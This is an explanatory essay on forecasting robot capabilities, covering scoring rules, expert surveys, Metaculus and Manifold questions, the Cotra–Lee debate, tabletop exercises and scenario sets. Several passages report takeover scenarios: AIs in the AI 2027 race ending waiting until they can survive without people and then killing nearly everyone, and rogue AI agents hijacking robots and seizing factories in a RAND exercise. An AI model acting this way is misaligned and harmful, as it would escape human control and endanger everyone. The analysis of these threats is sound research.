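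A forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. The economists gave the fastest scenario an average probability of 14%, but their median was 10%, because some high answers raised the average. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so the estimate can change as news arrives. On Manifold, the market price serves as the probability. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance can expect to profit by buying at 49%, and such purchases push the price up.

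### The Brier score

The Brier score is the most common way to score a probability:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. If that happens, their score will be (0.74 − 1)², or about 0.07. If it doesn't, it will be 0.74², or about 0.55.

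Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 74% and says so can expect a score of 0.74 × 0.068 + 0.26 × 0.548, or about 0.19. If the same forecaster says 90%, the expected score worsens to about 0.22. However, if the robot goes on sale, a forecaster who said 90% will score better than one who said 74%, so it takes many questions to separate skill from luck.

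Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance receives about four times the penalty of one who gave it 50% under the Brier score, and nearly seven times under the logarithmic score.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Each of the descriptions that Karger and colleagues used includes robots. The table gives the average probability from each group.

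| Scenario | Household robots at the end of 2030 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slower than most people and with occasional help | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Do both in any American home, as fast and reliably as most people, without help | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Do such jobs in any home in the world and fix the plumbing, better than most people | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

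In the moderate scenario, robots in advanced factories can switch tasks without much reprogramming. In the rapid scenario, they can do the full range of work there, including the most dexterous tasks. The rapid scenario is the closest of the three to what *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* assume, and every group thought it was the least likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, published under the same title, describes the moderate scenario's robots as able to "navigate homes and perform basic tasks". The survey's wording was much stricter. A robot that loads a dishwasher in twenty minutes, in a kitchen it has practised in, would fit the summary's description of the moderate scenario but belong in the slow scenario under the survey's wording.

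The economists' 47% is not the probability of such robots either, because the moderate scenario also includes self-driving taxis that can go anywhere and AI that can write publishable novels and do five-day programming jobs. An economist who expected very capable software but clumsy robots might reasonably choose it as the best overall match. Another might expect capable robots but choose the slow scenario because they expected disappointing progress in research and writing. The 61% that economists gave to the moderate and rapid scenarios together could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for household robots.

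*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even the slow scenario assumes some progress, so people who expect less had no option to choose. It cites Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, an analyst known for optimism about robots, who expects a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade. His forecast is better evidence against the moderate scenario than against the slow one, which requires only that robots do two chores in some homes, with help.

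If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist in the survey expected annual growth of 3.5% in the years before 2050, with 55% of American adults in the labour force, compared with about 62% now. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in twenty years. Binder and Forethought calculate that an economy run by robots could double in about one year.

Part of this gap comes from different assumptions, since capable robots exist in the rapid scenario, while Binder assumes that they replace all workers. But twenty years would be long enough to build many robots. The economists' reasons included slow adoption, the time needed to build power plants and robot factories, and the lack of any precedent for such growth in a rich country. The first two are arguments about delay, which are weaker for 2050 than for 2030, and the third is about past economic growth rather than robots. Karger and colleagues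 found that experts disagreed more about the effects of very capable AI than about when it would arrive, so agreement on a date for capable robots would leave most of the economic dispute unresolved.

### A share mistaken for a probability

The Institute also runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts described in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In June 2025 its members considered the same three scenarios, but they estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030. On average, the experts expected about 22% to choose the rapid scenario. The first version of the report presented this kind of answer as the probability of the scenario.

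The two can be very different. Suppose a respondent is certain that the panel will split 25% slow, 50% moderate and 25% rapid. The respondent should answer 25% for rapid, despite thinking there is no chance that rapid will come first. After critics on the forum explained the problem, the Institute revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The later survey of economists asked for a true probability, and its AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16%. The respondents were different people, so the change in wording may explain only part of the fall from 22%.

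Figures from older surveys are also easy to misread. The forum page describes a panel from 2020 and 2021 whose members expected 47% of the time spent on dishwashing to be automatable within ten years. That figure is a share of working time and is unrelated to the economists' 47%. In an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task. Their median for the automation of every occupation was 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

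### Robot questions on Metaculus

Epoch AI, which published the production estimates by Denain and Rivière, also has a series of ten robot questions on Metaculus. The forecaster who announced the series has posted several robot questions there, including the four in the table with Metaculus estimates from December 2026. The computer-building estimate comes from the question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

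| Event | Estimate | Forecasters | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| An organisation or state launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 80% | 31 | December 2026 |
| Robotics companies that reach a valuation above $100 billion before 2032 | 4.5 | 15 | December 2026 |
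| Chinese makers' share of high-precision reducer shipments by the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 | December 2026 |

Of these forecasters' estimates, the estimate about building a house supports the scenarios most directly, because building a house takes many kinds of manual work. But it is the median of only sixteen people's forecasts. The forecast for the $500 billion project moved by 9% in one week.

Estimates for other jobs are much later. In October 2025, the median date for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and June 2038. A question on the same platform about a robot able to change a baby's nappy (Metaculus, 2024) had a median of July 2041. Changing a nappy takes less strength and planning than housework, but a mistake could injure a child. The 18 people who answered may also have been more sceptical than the 53 who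 answered the household question.

The platform's best-known question on AGI has far more participants, about 1,800. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, their median date in March 2026 was September 2032. To count, a system must pass all of several tests, including a two-hour conversation with hostile judges and a test of general robotic ability that involves assembling a complicated model car. Forecasters who give the whole set a 50% chance by that date must therefore give the robot test at least 50%. This is useful evidence, but only about assembling a model car, and most participants probably thought harder about the rest of the question.

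Comparing forecasts can also reveal inconsistencies. In October 2025, 23 Metaculus forecasters answering *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* gave a median of 3.5 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects shipments for all purposes to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, which would total about 2.4 million over the five years at a constant growth rate. At least one of the forecasts must be far off, since domestic sales can't exceed total shipments. Metaculus forecasters did express wide uncertainty in an earlier round of the question in November 2024, when the middle half of the probability ran from 1.6 to 11.3 million, a sevenfold range.

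### Two household robots

Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* stood at 74% in July 2026, with 112 forecasters. Manifold has a market with the same deadline, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. The two have different requirements, although both seem to be about whether people will soon have a useful robot at home.

| Requirement | Metaculus, in the question's title | Manifold |
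|---|---|---|
| Price | Under $20,000 | No limit |
| Availability | On sale | Independent evidence from real homes |
| Skill | Can learn new tasks from video | Does at least five kinds of chore |
| Failures | No limit | At most 5%, counting any error that a person has to fix |
| Speed | No limit | Up to five times as long as a person |

A robot could satisfy the Metaculus title or the Manifold question without doing much to replace paid cleaners. A $19,000 robot that learns to fold towels from a video but drops every third one could satisfy the Metaculus title, though it would fail on Manifold. A $300,000 prototype that does five chores well, but takes 50 minutes to empty a dishwasher that a person empties in ten, could satisfy only the Manifold question.

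The Robot Report writes that 1X offers its humanoid NEO for $20,000, one dollar over the question's price limit, and says the robot can learn from internet video. A small discount could decide the question without any change in what robots can do. 1X also plans a subscription at $499 a month, or $17,964 over three years, but the title doesn't make clear whether that would count. Forecasters on Metaculus list uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a positive result more likely.

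The two markets' figures come from different dates, so the gap between them should not be attributed to the wording of the questions. The last available Manifold figure, 49%, is from a December 2025 copy of the market and is seven months older than the 74% on Metaculus. The Metaculus question stood at 45% in October 2025, so the two probabilities were almost the same in late 2025, although they were for very different machines.

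Small changes to the failure limit would also matter to a household. With five chores a day and a 5% failure rate, someone has to step in about once every four days. Karger and colleagues included a stricter question about a robot on sale that does four out of five chores as well as the median person, succeeding in more than 99% of attempts. That robot would need help less than once every twenty days. A family might put up with either, but an agency that cleans a hundred homes a day would have 25 failures a day with the first robot and fewer than five with the second.

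### A prediction about investment that failed

The State of AI report, an annual review of the field, once predicted that "Investment in humanoids trails off as companies struggle to achieve product-market fit." Product-market fit means a product that enough customers want to keep buying. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reports that investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The robot maker Figure raised more than $1 billion of that, at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its value nineteen months earlier. Even without Figure, the total would have been well above 2024's.

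The prediction combined a claim that robots would sell poorly with a claim that investment would fall as a result. But investors were paying for the chance that general-purpose AI would make robots useful later, so weak sales didn't deter them. State of AI counted the prediction as wrong, although the claim about sales may still prove right. Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% chance to weak sales, and a 50% chance to falling investment if sales were weak. The combined prediction would have had a 40% chance, and its failure would be very little evidence about whether the 80% was reasonable.

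The same confusion is possible with the Metaculus estimates. The forecasts of valuations above $100 billion and of a $500 billion project are about money, and both could come true while robots still fail at most jobs. They are relevant to production because factories need funding. State of AI now recommends tracking whether customers renew after a pilot, how many hours the robots work, and how often people step in. A forecasting question about renewals would be a much better test of whether humanoids are useful than one about valuations.

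A question about investment also needs a named source. Fortune reports Bank of America's estimate that humanoid companies raised $4.3 billion in 2025, over 40% more than State of AI's figure. Investment rose by either figure, so the choice of source didn't affect this prediction, but it would have decided a question about whether funding would pass $4 billion.

### How much weight the answers deserve

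A group's average is usually more accurate than a typical member because individual errors partly cancel out. This works much less well when people make the same errors. If n forecasters have equally large errors and any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For the 31 people who forecast the $500 billion project, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of about two independent forecasters, and a correlation of 0.2 would leave between four and five.

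Nobody has measured the correlation between forecasters' errors on these questions, but it is unlikely to be low. Forecasters cite the same Physical Intelligence announcement as a reason for optimism about both the $20,000 robot and the computer-building robot. On a question about military robots, they cite a ten-month doubling time for four-legged robots, the same figure Denain and Rivière give. If that estimate is wrong, everyone who relied on it will be wrong in the same direction. Karger and colleagues told their respondents what the earlier LEAP experts had answered, so the agreement between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it looks.

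Expertise is another problem. Karger and colleagues chose people who study the economy, build AI systems or work on AI policy, and did not set out to recruit roboticists or production engineers. An economist may know how long factories take to adopt new machines but not how quickly finger joints wear out, and a developer of language models may be a good judge of robot planning but know little about gears. Asking each group about its own part of the problem would help, although roboticists may be too hopeful about their own work.

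The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that AI experts usually expect more progress than superforecasters when the two groups differ. That doesn't mean the experts are too optimistic, because superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, and skill at those may not carry over to technology.

Direct evidence about how well people forecast robots will take years to arrive, because many of the questions run to 2030 or beyond. A question about when a machine will match a kindergartner at building with LEGO could provide an earlier test. In October 2025 it had 219 forecasters, more than any other robot question here except the one on AGI, and their median date was 30 March 2027.

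## Testing a scenario by debate, role-play and changed assumptions

Surveys and forecasting platforms usually ask about one event at a time. In a scenario, the events depend on each other, so a mistake about robots in 2028 can undermine everything that happens in 2030. Researchers can look for such mistakes by having two informed people debate the scenario, acting it out, changing one assumption and following the effects, or comparing it with rival scenarios.

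### Two forecasters on AI that needs no people

In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra's test is whether AI systems could carry on if a plague killed everyone. They would have to keep the power plants running, repair what broke, mine quartz, turn it into chips and increase their own numbers. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

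Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids aren't very useful but disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming poor control. If she is right, better AI could take over bodies that factories already make by the tens of thousands, and the question becomes how many bodies it needs. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands, and he worries about energy use, reliability and repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

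Cotra asked Lee whether he would extend the trend, as people do for solar panels, if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said this wouldn't solve the repair problem. He imagined a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week of work.

If a thousand robots each broke once a week and each repair took two hours, 36 technicians working eight-hour days could keep up. At the same rate, ten million robots would need about 360,000 technicians and 520 million elbow motors a year. If robots could do the repairs, the labour would take only about 1% of the fleet's time, or two hours in every 168. Lee's objection is therefore strongest while people have to do the repairs, and after that it is mostly about the supply of parts.

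They also disagree about how many people the last human jobs would need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and asks whether a few thousand might be enough once there are millions of robots. Lee says no, because the remaining jobs are scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

Cotra would like someone to count these people regularly. Suppose there are 30 million now. Automating 99% of their work would leave 300,000, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. To reach 3,000 in ten years, the number would have to halve every nine months. It needn't fall steadily, but anyone who shares Cotra's timeline should expect a large fall well before the ten years end.

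In the interview, each says what they would watch over the next two to three years. Cotra would plot the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids made. If general-purpose robot control stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. She would also look for machines of any kind taking over more work in chip factories and power production.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would expect self-sufficiency sooner if robots were cheap and reliable, even with poor hands, because industry could redesign its machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were likely to remain essential. Cotra would count the same development as progress, as long as machines were taking over more of the work. The same observation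 would therefore push the two forecasts in opposite directions, which makes this the most informative disagreement in the interview.

Some of these indicators have already moved. GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's success rate on XDOF's real robots in two months, so robot control hasn't stagnated. Counterpoint estimates that companies shipped more than twice as many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 as manufacturers made in all of 2025. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. But much of the recent growth came from robots that don't work in factories, and there is much less evidence of progress on repairs than of growth in numbers.

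Even a clear signal wouldn't settle the argument. Suppose Cotra gives self-sufficient AI a 55% chance within ten years and Lee gives it 5%. They then observe a signal that is three times as likely if such AI will arrive in that time than if it won't. Cotra should move to about 79% and Lee to about 14%. Lee would need three independent signals of that strength to get past 50%.

A debate can show which points a forecast depends on, but it can't settle them. Cotra says she would want to learn more about touch and the physical limits of robot hands. She could learn more about that from engineers who build robot hands than from another debate with Lee.

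### Acting a scenario out

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AIs and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. The project has developed and run more than 30 versions of it, with players including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose that moment as the last part of the story it considers anywhere close to a robust prediction.

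In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. Dice determined the AI's values, but its abilities grew at the pace in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did.

The project's description of the exercise doesn't mention robots. They arrive in 2028 in *AI 2027*, so they would probably come up when a player orders a robot factory or the facilitator announces one. The facilitator would then have to decide how soon the robots work, which nobody can discover by playing. Adler notes that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. A player's guess about what one could do with a car factory has the same weakness.

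Most runs end with superintelligence, but this is very weak evidence that superintelligence is likely, because the organisers start with a superhuman coder and set the pace from there. The runs are better evidence about how people might react. For example, some governments let the leading company take power, and some runs include an invasion of Taiwan. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, so any agreement between the scenario and the exercises is partly circular.

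The length of the game also limits what players see. Four hours leaves time for at most eight rounds, which cover two years if each represents three months. Robots that arrived five years after superintelligence would never appear in the game.

Robots have a larger part in an exercise from the research organisation RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which a total of 50 participants played senior national security officials advising the US president. In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking control of factories.

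The script fixes all of this in advance, so the exercise can't show whether an AI could keep a captured factory running without its workers. But in every run, players wanted to shut down dangerous machines and doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and many robots might come from foreign companies whose help they would need. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. The case for such switches doesn't depend on when robots become skilled, because a hijacked car can kill people without any dexterity.

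Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in another game, Intelligence Rising, governments that see themselves falling behind in AI sometimes take military action to stop the leader. Robots could make such attacks more likely, because a robot factory is easier to spot by satellite than a better algorithm. To explore this, a game's organisers would have to include robot factories and decide how visible they are.

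Organisers can also change the opening assumptions. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animal welfare, ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged and then wrote a new starting scenario about animals. An organiser interested in robots could roll dice to decide whether skilled robots arrive two, five or ten years after AI masters mental work. Comparing the games would show which decisions depend on the delay, but not which delay is realistic.

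### Delaying the robots

A reader can test different delays without a game by using sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption at a time to see how much the conclusion changes. *AI 2027* is a good candidate because it gives a clear order of events. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland says that AI reaches superintelligence during 2027 and that robots start building more robots in 2028. In the race ending, the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, after waiting until they are almost certain that they can survive without people.

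Suppose that AI can do all mental work by the end of 2027 and that skilled robots follow two, five or ten years later. Suppose also that mass production and self-sufficiency then take as long as they do in the story, or about six months and two years. The race ending changes as follows:

| Event and its date in the story | Two-year lag | Five-year lag | Ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research, 2027 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
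| The US and China agree on new AI chips, 2028 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Factories make a million robots a month, end of 2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2038 |
| AIs can survive without people, 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2034 | End of 2039 |

AI research can still be automated if the robots are delayed, because the work happens inside computers. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes an opposing view, in which AI progress needs more chips and chip factories take years to build. AI would then improve and automate the economy, including chip factories, in small steps over decades. *AI 2027* instead assumes that AI researchers find ways to get more out of existing chips. A reader who doubts that assumption has reason to delay the software as well as the robots.

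A two-year lag in robotics leaves the scenario's plot much the same. With a five-year lag, AI could do all the desk work for years while people still ran the mines, power plants and chip factories. A hostile AI would need those people alive and working until about the end of 2034, so they would have more time to notice the danger and could stop it by refusing to work. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doesn't think people would accept this, and hopes they wouldn't.

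A ten-year lag would put three American presidential elections between superintelligence and skilled robots. Politics seems unlikely to follow the story for that long, so the dates in the last column are the least reliable.

The robot events in *AI 2040* are more sensitive to these lags. In that scenario, AIs match top human experts around 2035, so the same lags would put skilled robots in 2037, 2040 or 2045. The ceiling on robot numbers would no longer matter in 2032, and nobody would have reason to pay $200,000 for a permit. It would also be hard to explain why only 8% of Americans still had jobs in 2036–37. The treaty and the arrival of superintelligence in 2040 could stay unchanged.

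The reason for the delay affects what else should change. If robots are late because their hands keep wearing out, AI could still be brilliant at research and direct human workers. But if they are late because AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations, it would probably be worse at research too, and the events of 2027 should also happen later. A ten-year lag is difficult to reconcile with Kokotajlo's definition of superintelligence, which would need no more data than a person to learn to operate a robot. The lag would need a cause outside the AI, such as the law or a shortage of parts.

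If robots take longer to become skilled, the production build-up that follows might also be shorter, because gear makers could expand in the meantime. They would do this only if they were confident that skilled robots were coming.

### Scenarios that disagree with each other

A single scenario, even with its dates changed, keeps most of its authors' picture of the world. Government planners often write several contrasting ones instead. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, has five scenarios based on three levels of AI progress. Each level comes with a level of robot skill:

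| AI in 2030 | Robots in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Do specific, repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories |
| Matches most people at most mental tasks | Do some tasks in variable conditions, but are uncommon outside industry |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Do complex tasks in changing surroundings, in many industries |

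In GO-Science's scenarios, robots' physical skill rises with AI's mental skill at every level. No scenario has AI outperforming every expert while robots can only repeat fixed tasks, so the set can't be used to test whether the two kinds of skill go together. This is because GO-Science varied six broad uncertainties, such as capability and adoption, and treated physical skill as one part of capability.

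GO-Science separates what robots can do from how widely people use them. Even in its fastest scenario, liability, safety standards, public acceptance and cost make the large-scale automation of physical work lag behind that of mental work. Large-scale automation of physical work becomes increasingly likely to arrive by 2040. This is much slower than in *AI 2027*, although the two describe fairly similar AI capabilities in 2030.

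The Centre for Future Generations, a European research organisation, used a more mechanical method. Its researchers listed 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or less relevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

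None of the nine questions is about robots. The researchers left out factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses. Leaving out robots makes sense if skilled robots reliably follow automated AI research. But if robot hands wearing out or a shortage of gears could delay them by a decade, they deserve a tenth question, which would double the number of combinations to 1,024. The choice of questions therefore reflects a view about how long robots will lag behind automated AI research.

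The stories from this process appear in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). In the Take-off scenario, AI agents spread through offices faster than any earlier technology, partly because nobody has to install anything physical. That reason doesn't apply to robots, so they might not spread as fast. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress has stalled by late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's recent gains at controlling robots are one sign that this hasn't happened, so that scenario now deserves less weight.

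Neither organisation assigns probabilities to its scenarios, so GO-Science's Take-off doesn't have a one-in-five chance just because it is one of five. The Centre also dropped some combinations that it considered plausible, such as powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, because they were less useful for policy, so a future's absence from the set is not evidence that it is unlikely.

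Departments can adapt these scenario sets to their own work. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care assumed advanced AI and used three of the GO-Science scenarios to examine how health and care services would cope. Scenarios for social care could usefully vary robot skill separately, because an AI that writes excellent care plans but can't lift a patient would leave most of the need for carers in place.

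Fiction has nearly the opposite bias. Shahar Avin, in a survey of ways to explore AI futures, notes that storytellers face pressure to give AI a physical form such as a robot. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future published one policy study that does make robots its subject, *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025).

### Outside reviewers and the authors' replies

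Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication. The AI Futures Project also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone whose argument would have led the authors to write a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The authors are also willing to bet against people who disagree with a forecast. These are good incentives for correcting facts, but weak ones for an engineer of robot hands who would need a week to work out what is wrong with the robot dates. A bet could still make that week worthwhile.

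A long list of reviewers also doesn't show how much the authors could change. Lifland told AXRP that adjusting the computing figures was fairly easy, but that moving the story to 2028 or halving the speed of AI progress would have been a lot of work. The authors therefore made few such changes. A reviewer with a strong case for later robots would have faced the same difficulty, because much of the plot after 2027 depends on robots.

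The Centre for Future Generations changed the plot of its scenario after review. The first draft assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some of the Centre's 20 outside experts thought the rivalry could settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The Centre had excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence. That rule would be a drawback for a robot scenario, because much of the evidence on how long robot hands last comes from the companies that make and use them.

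Some replies to *AI 2040*'s critics are more useful to readers than others. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objected that researchers could still publish an algorithm powerful enough to make superintelligence run on modest hardware. One author answered that banning such publications would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to a ban with enough political support. Readers can weigh that trade-off, but the team's reply that progress in mental work and robotics is "correlated" is harder to test because it includes no probability.

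### Multiplying the steps

Readers can also break a robot forecast into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. One example is the forecast that by the mid-2030s factories will have made millions of robots that do skilled manual work at competitive cost. The numbers below are illustrative, and each is the probability that a step succeeds if the steps above it have succeeded.

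| Step | Cautious estimate | Running total | Hopeful estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable AI exists by 2031 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| AI controls robots as well as trained workers do | 0.6 | 30% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Robot bodies are durable and cheap enough | 0.6 | 18% | 0.8 | 32% |
| Factories make millions of them | 0.6 | 11% | 0.8 | 26% |

Someone could hesitate between 0.6 and 0.8 for each of the robot steps, and choosing 0.8 instead of 0.6 for all of them more than doubles the result. The table is mainly useful for showing where two people disagree. If Cotra and Lee each filled it in, they would probably differ most over robot bodies.

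People often go wrong by multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent. The robot steps are likely to succeed or fail together. Better AI would help engineers design stronger hands, and robots that worked well would attract the money to build factories. Suppose robotics is equally likely to be easy, with a 0.9 chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 0.3 chance at each. The average for every step is still 0.6, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.3^3, or about 38%, compared with 22% if the steps were independent. After multiplying by the 0.5 for remote-capable AI, the total is 19% rather than 11%.

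The chain also leaves out other ways to reach the same result. Lee's cheap robots with poor hands might be enough if companies redesigned their machines. If such redesign gave robots a 30% chance of succeeding where the original bodies failed, the probability for the body step would rise from 0.6 to 0.72, and the cautious total from 11% to 13%. Robots might also become skilled through ordinary engineering before AI could do every desk job, as in *AI 2040*. If they had an 8% chance of succeeding without remote-capable AI by 2031, the total would rise another four percentage points, to 17%.

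Which routes count depends on the forecast. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might come from tiny, partly biological machines that superintelligent systems design in a laboratory. This route would raise the probability of AI surviving without people, but it wouldn't fulfil a forecast about humanoids.

The number of steps can also distort the estimate. Seven steps with a probability of 0.8 each give 21%, and a sceptic can nearly always find another step to add, such as permits or insurance. If an earlier step already covered the new one, the chain counts the same obstacle twice. An enthusiast can raise the estimate by leaving out a step, such as repairs.

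A related problem is that each detail added to a scenario makes the exact story less likely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in *AI 2027*. The robot dates could still be right if those goals were wrong, so a reader should judge the dates separately. But choosing the most likely outcome at every point doesn't produce a realistic story either. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chose the likelier outcome would never include it, although it has about a 67% chance of happening within three years (1 − 0.97^36).

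One way to check a chain is to add up the ways it can fail. In the cautious version, the forecast fails 50% of the time because remote-capable AI doesn't arrive by 2031, 20% because of poor control, 12% because of the robots' bodies and 7% because of production. Someone who thinks gears and factories are the biggest obstacle should find 7% far too low. Production looks like a small problem in this chain only because most of the failures happen at earlier steps.
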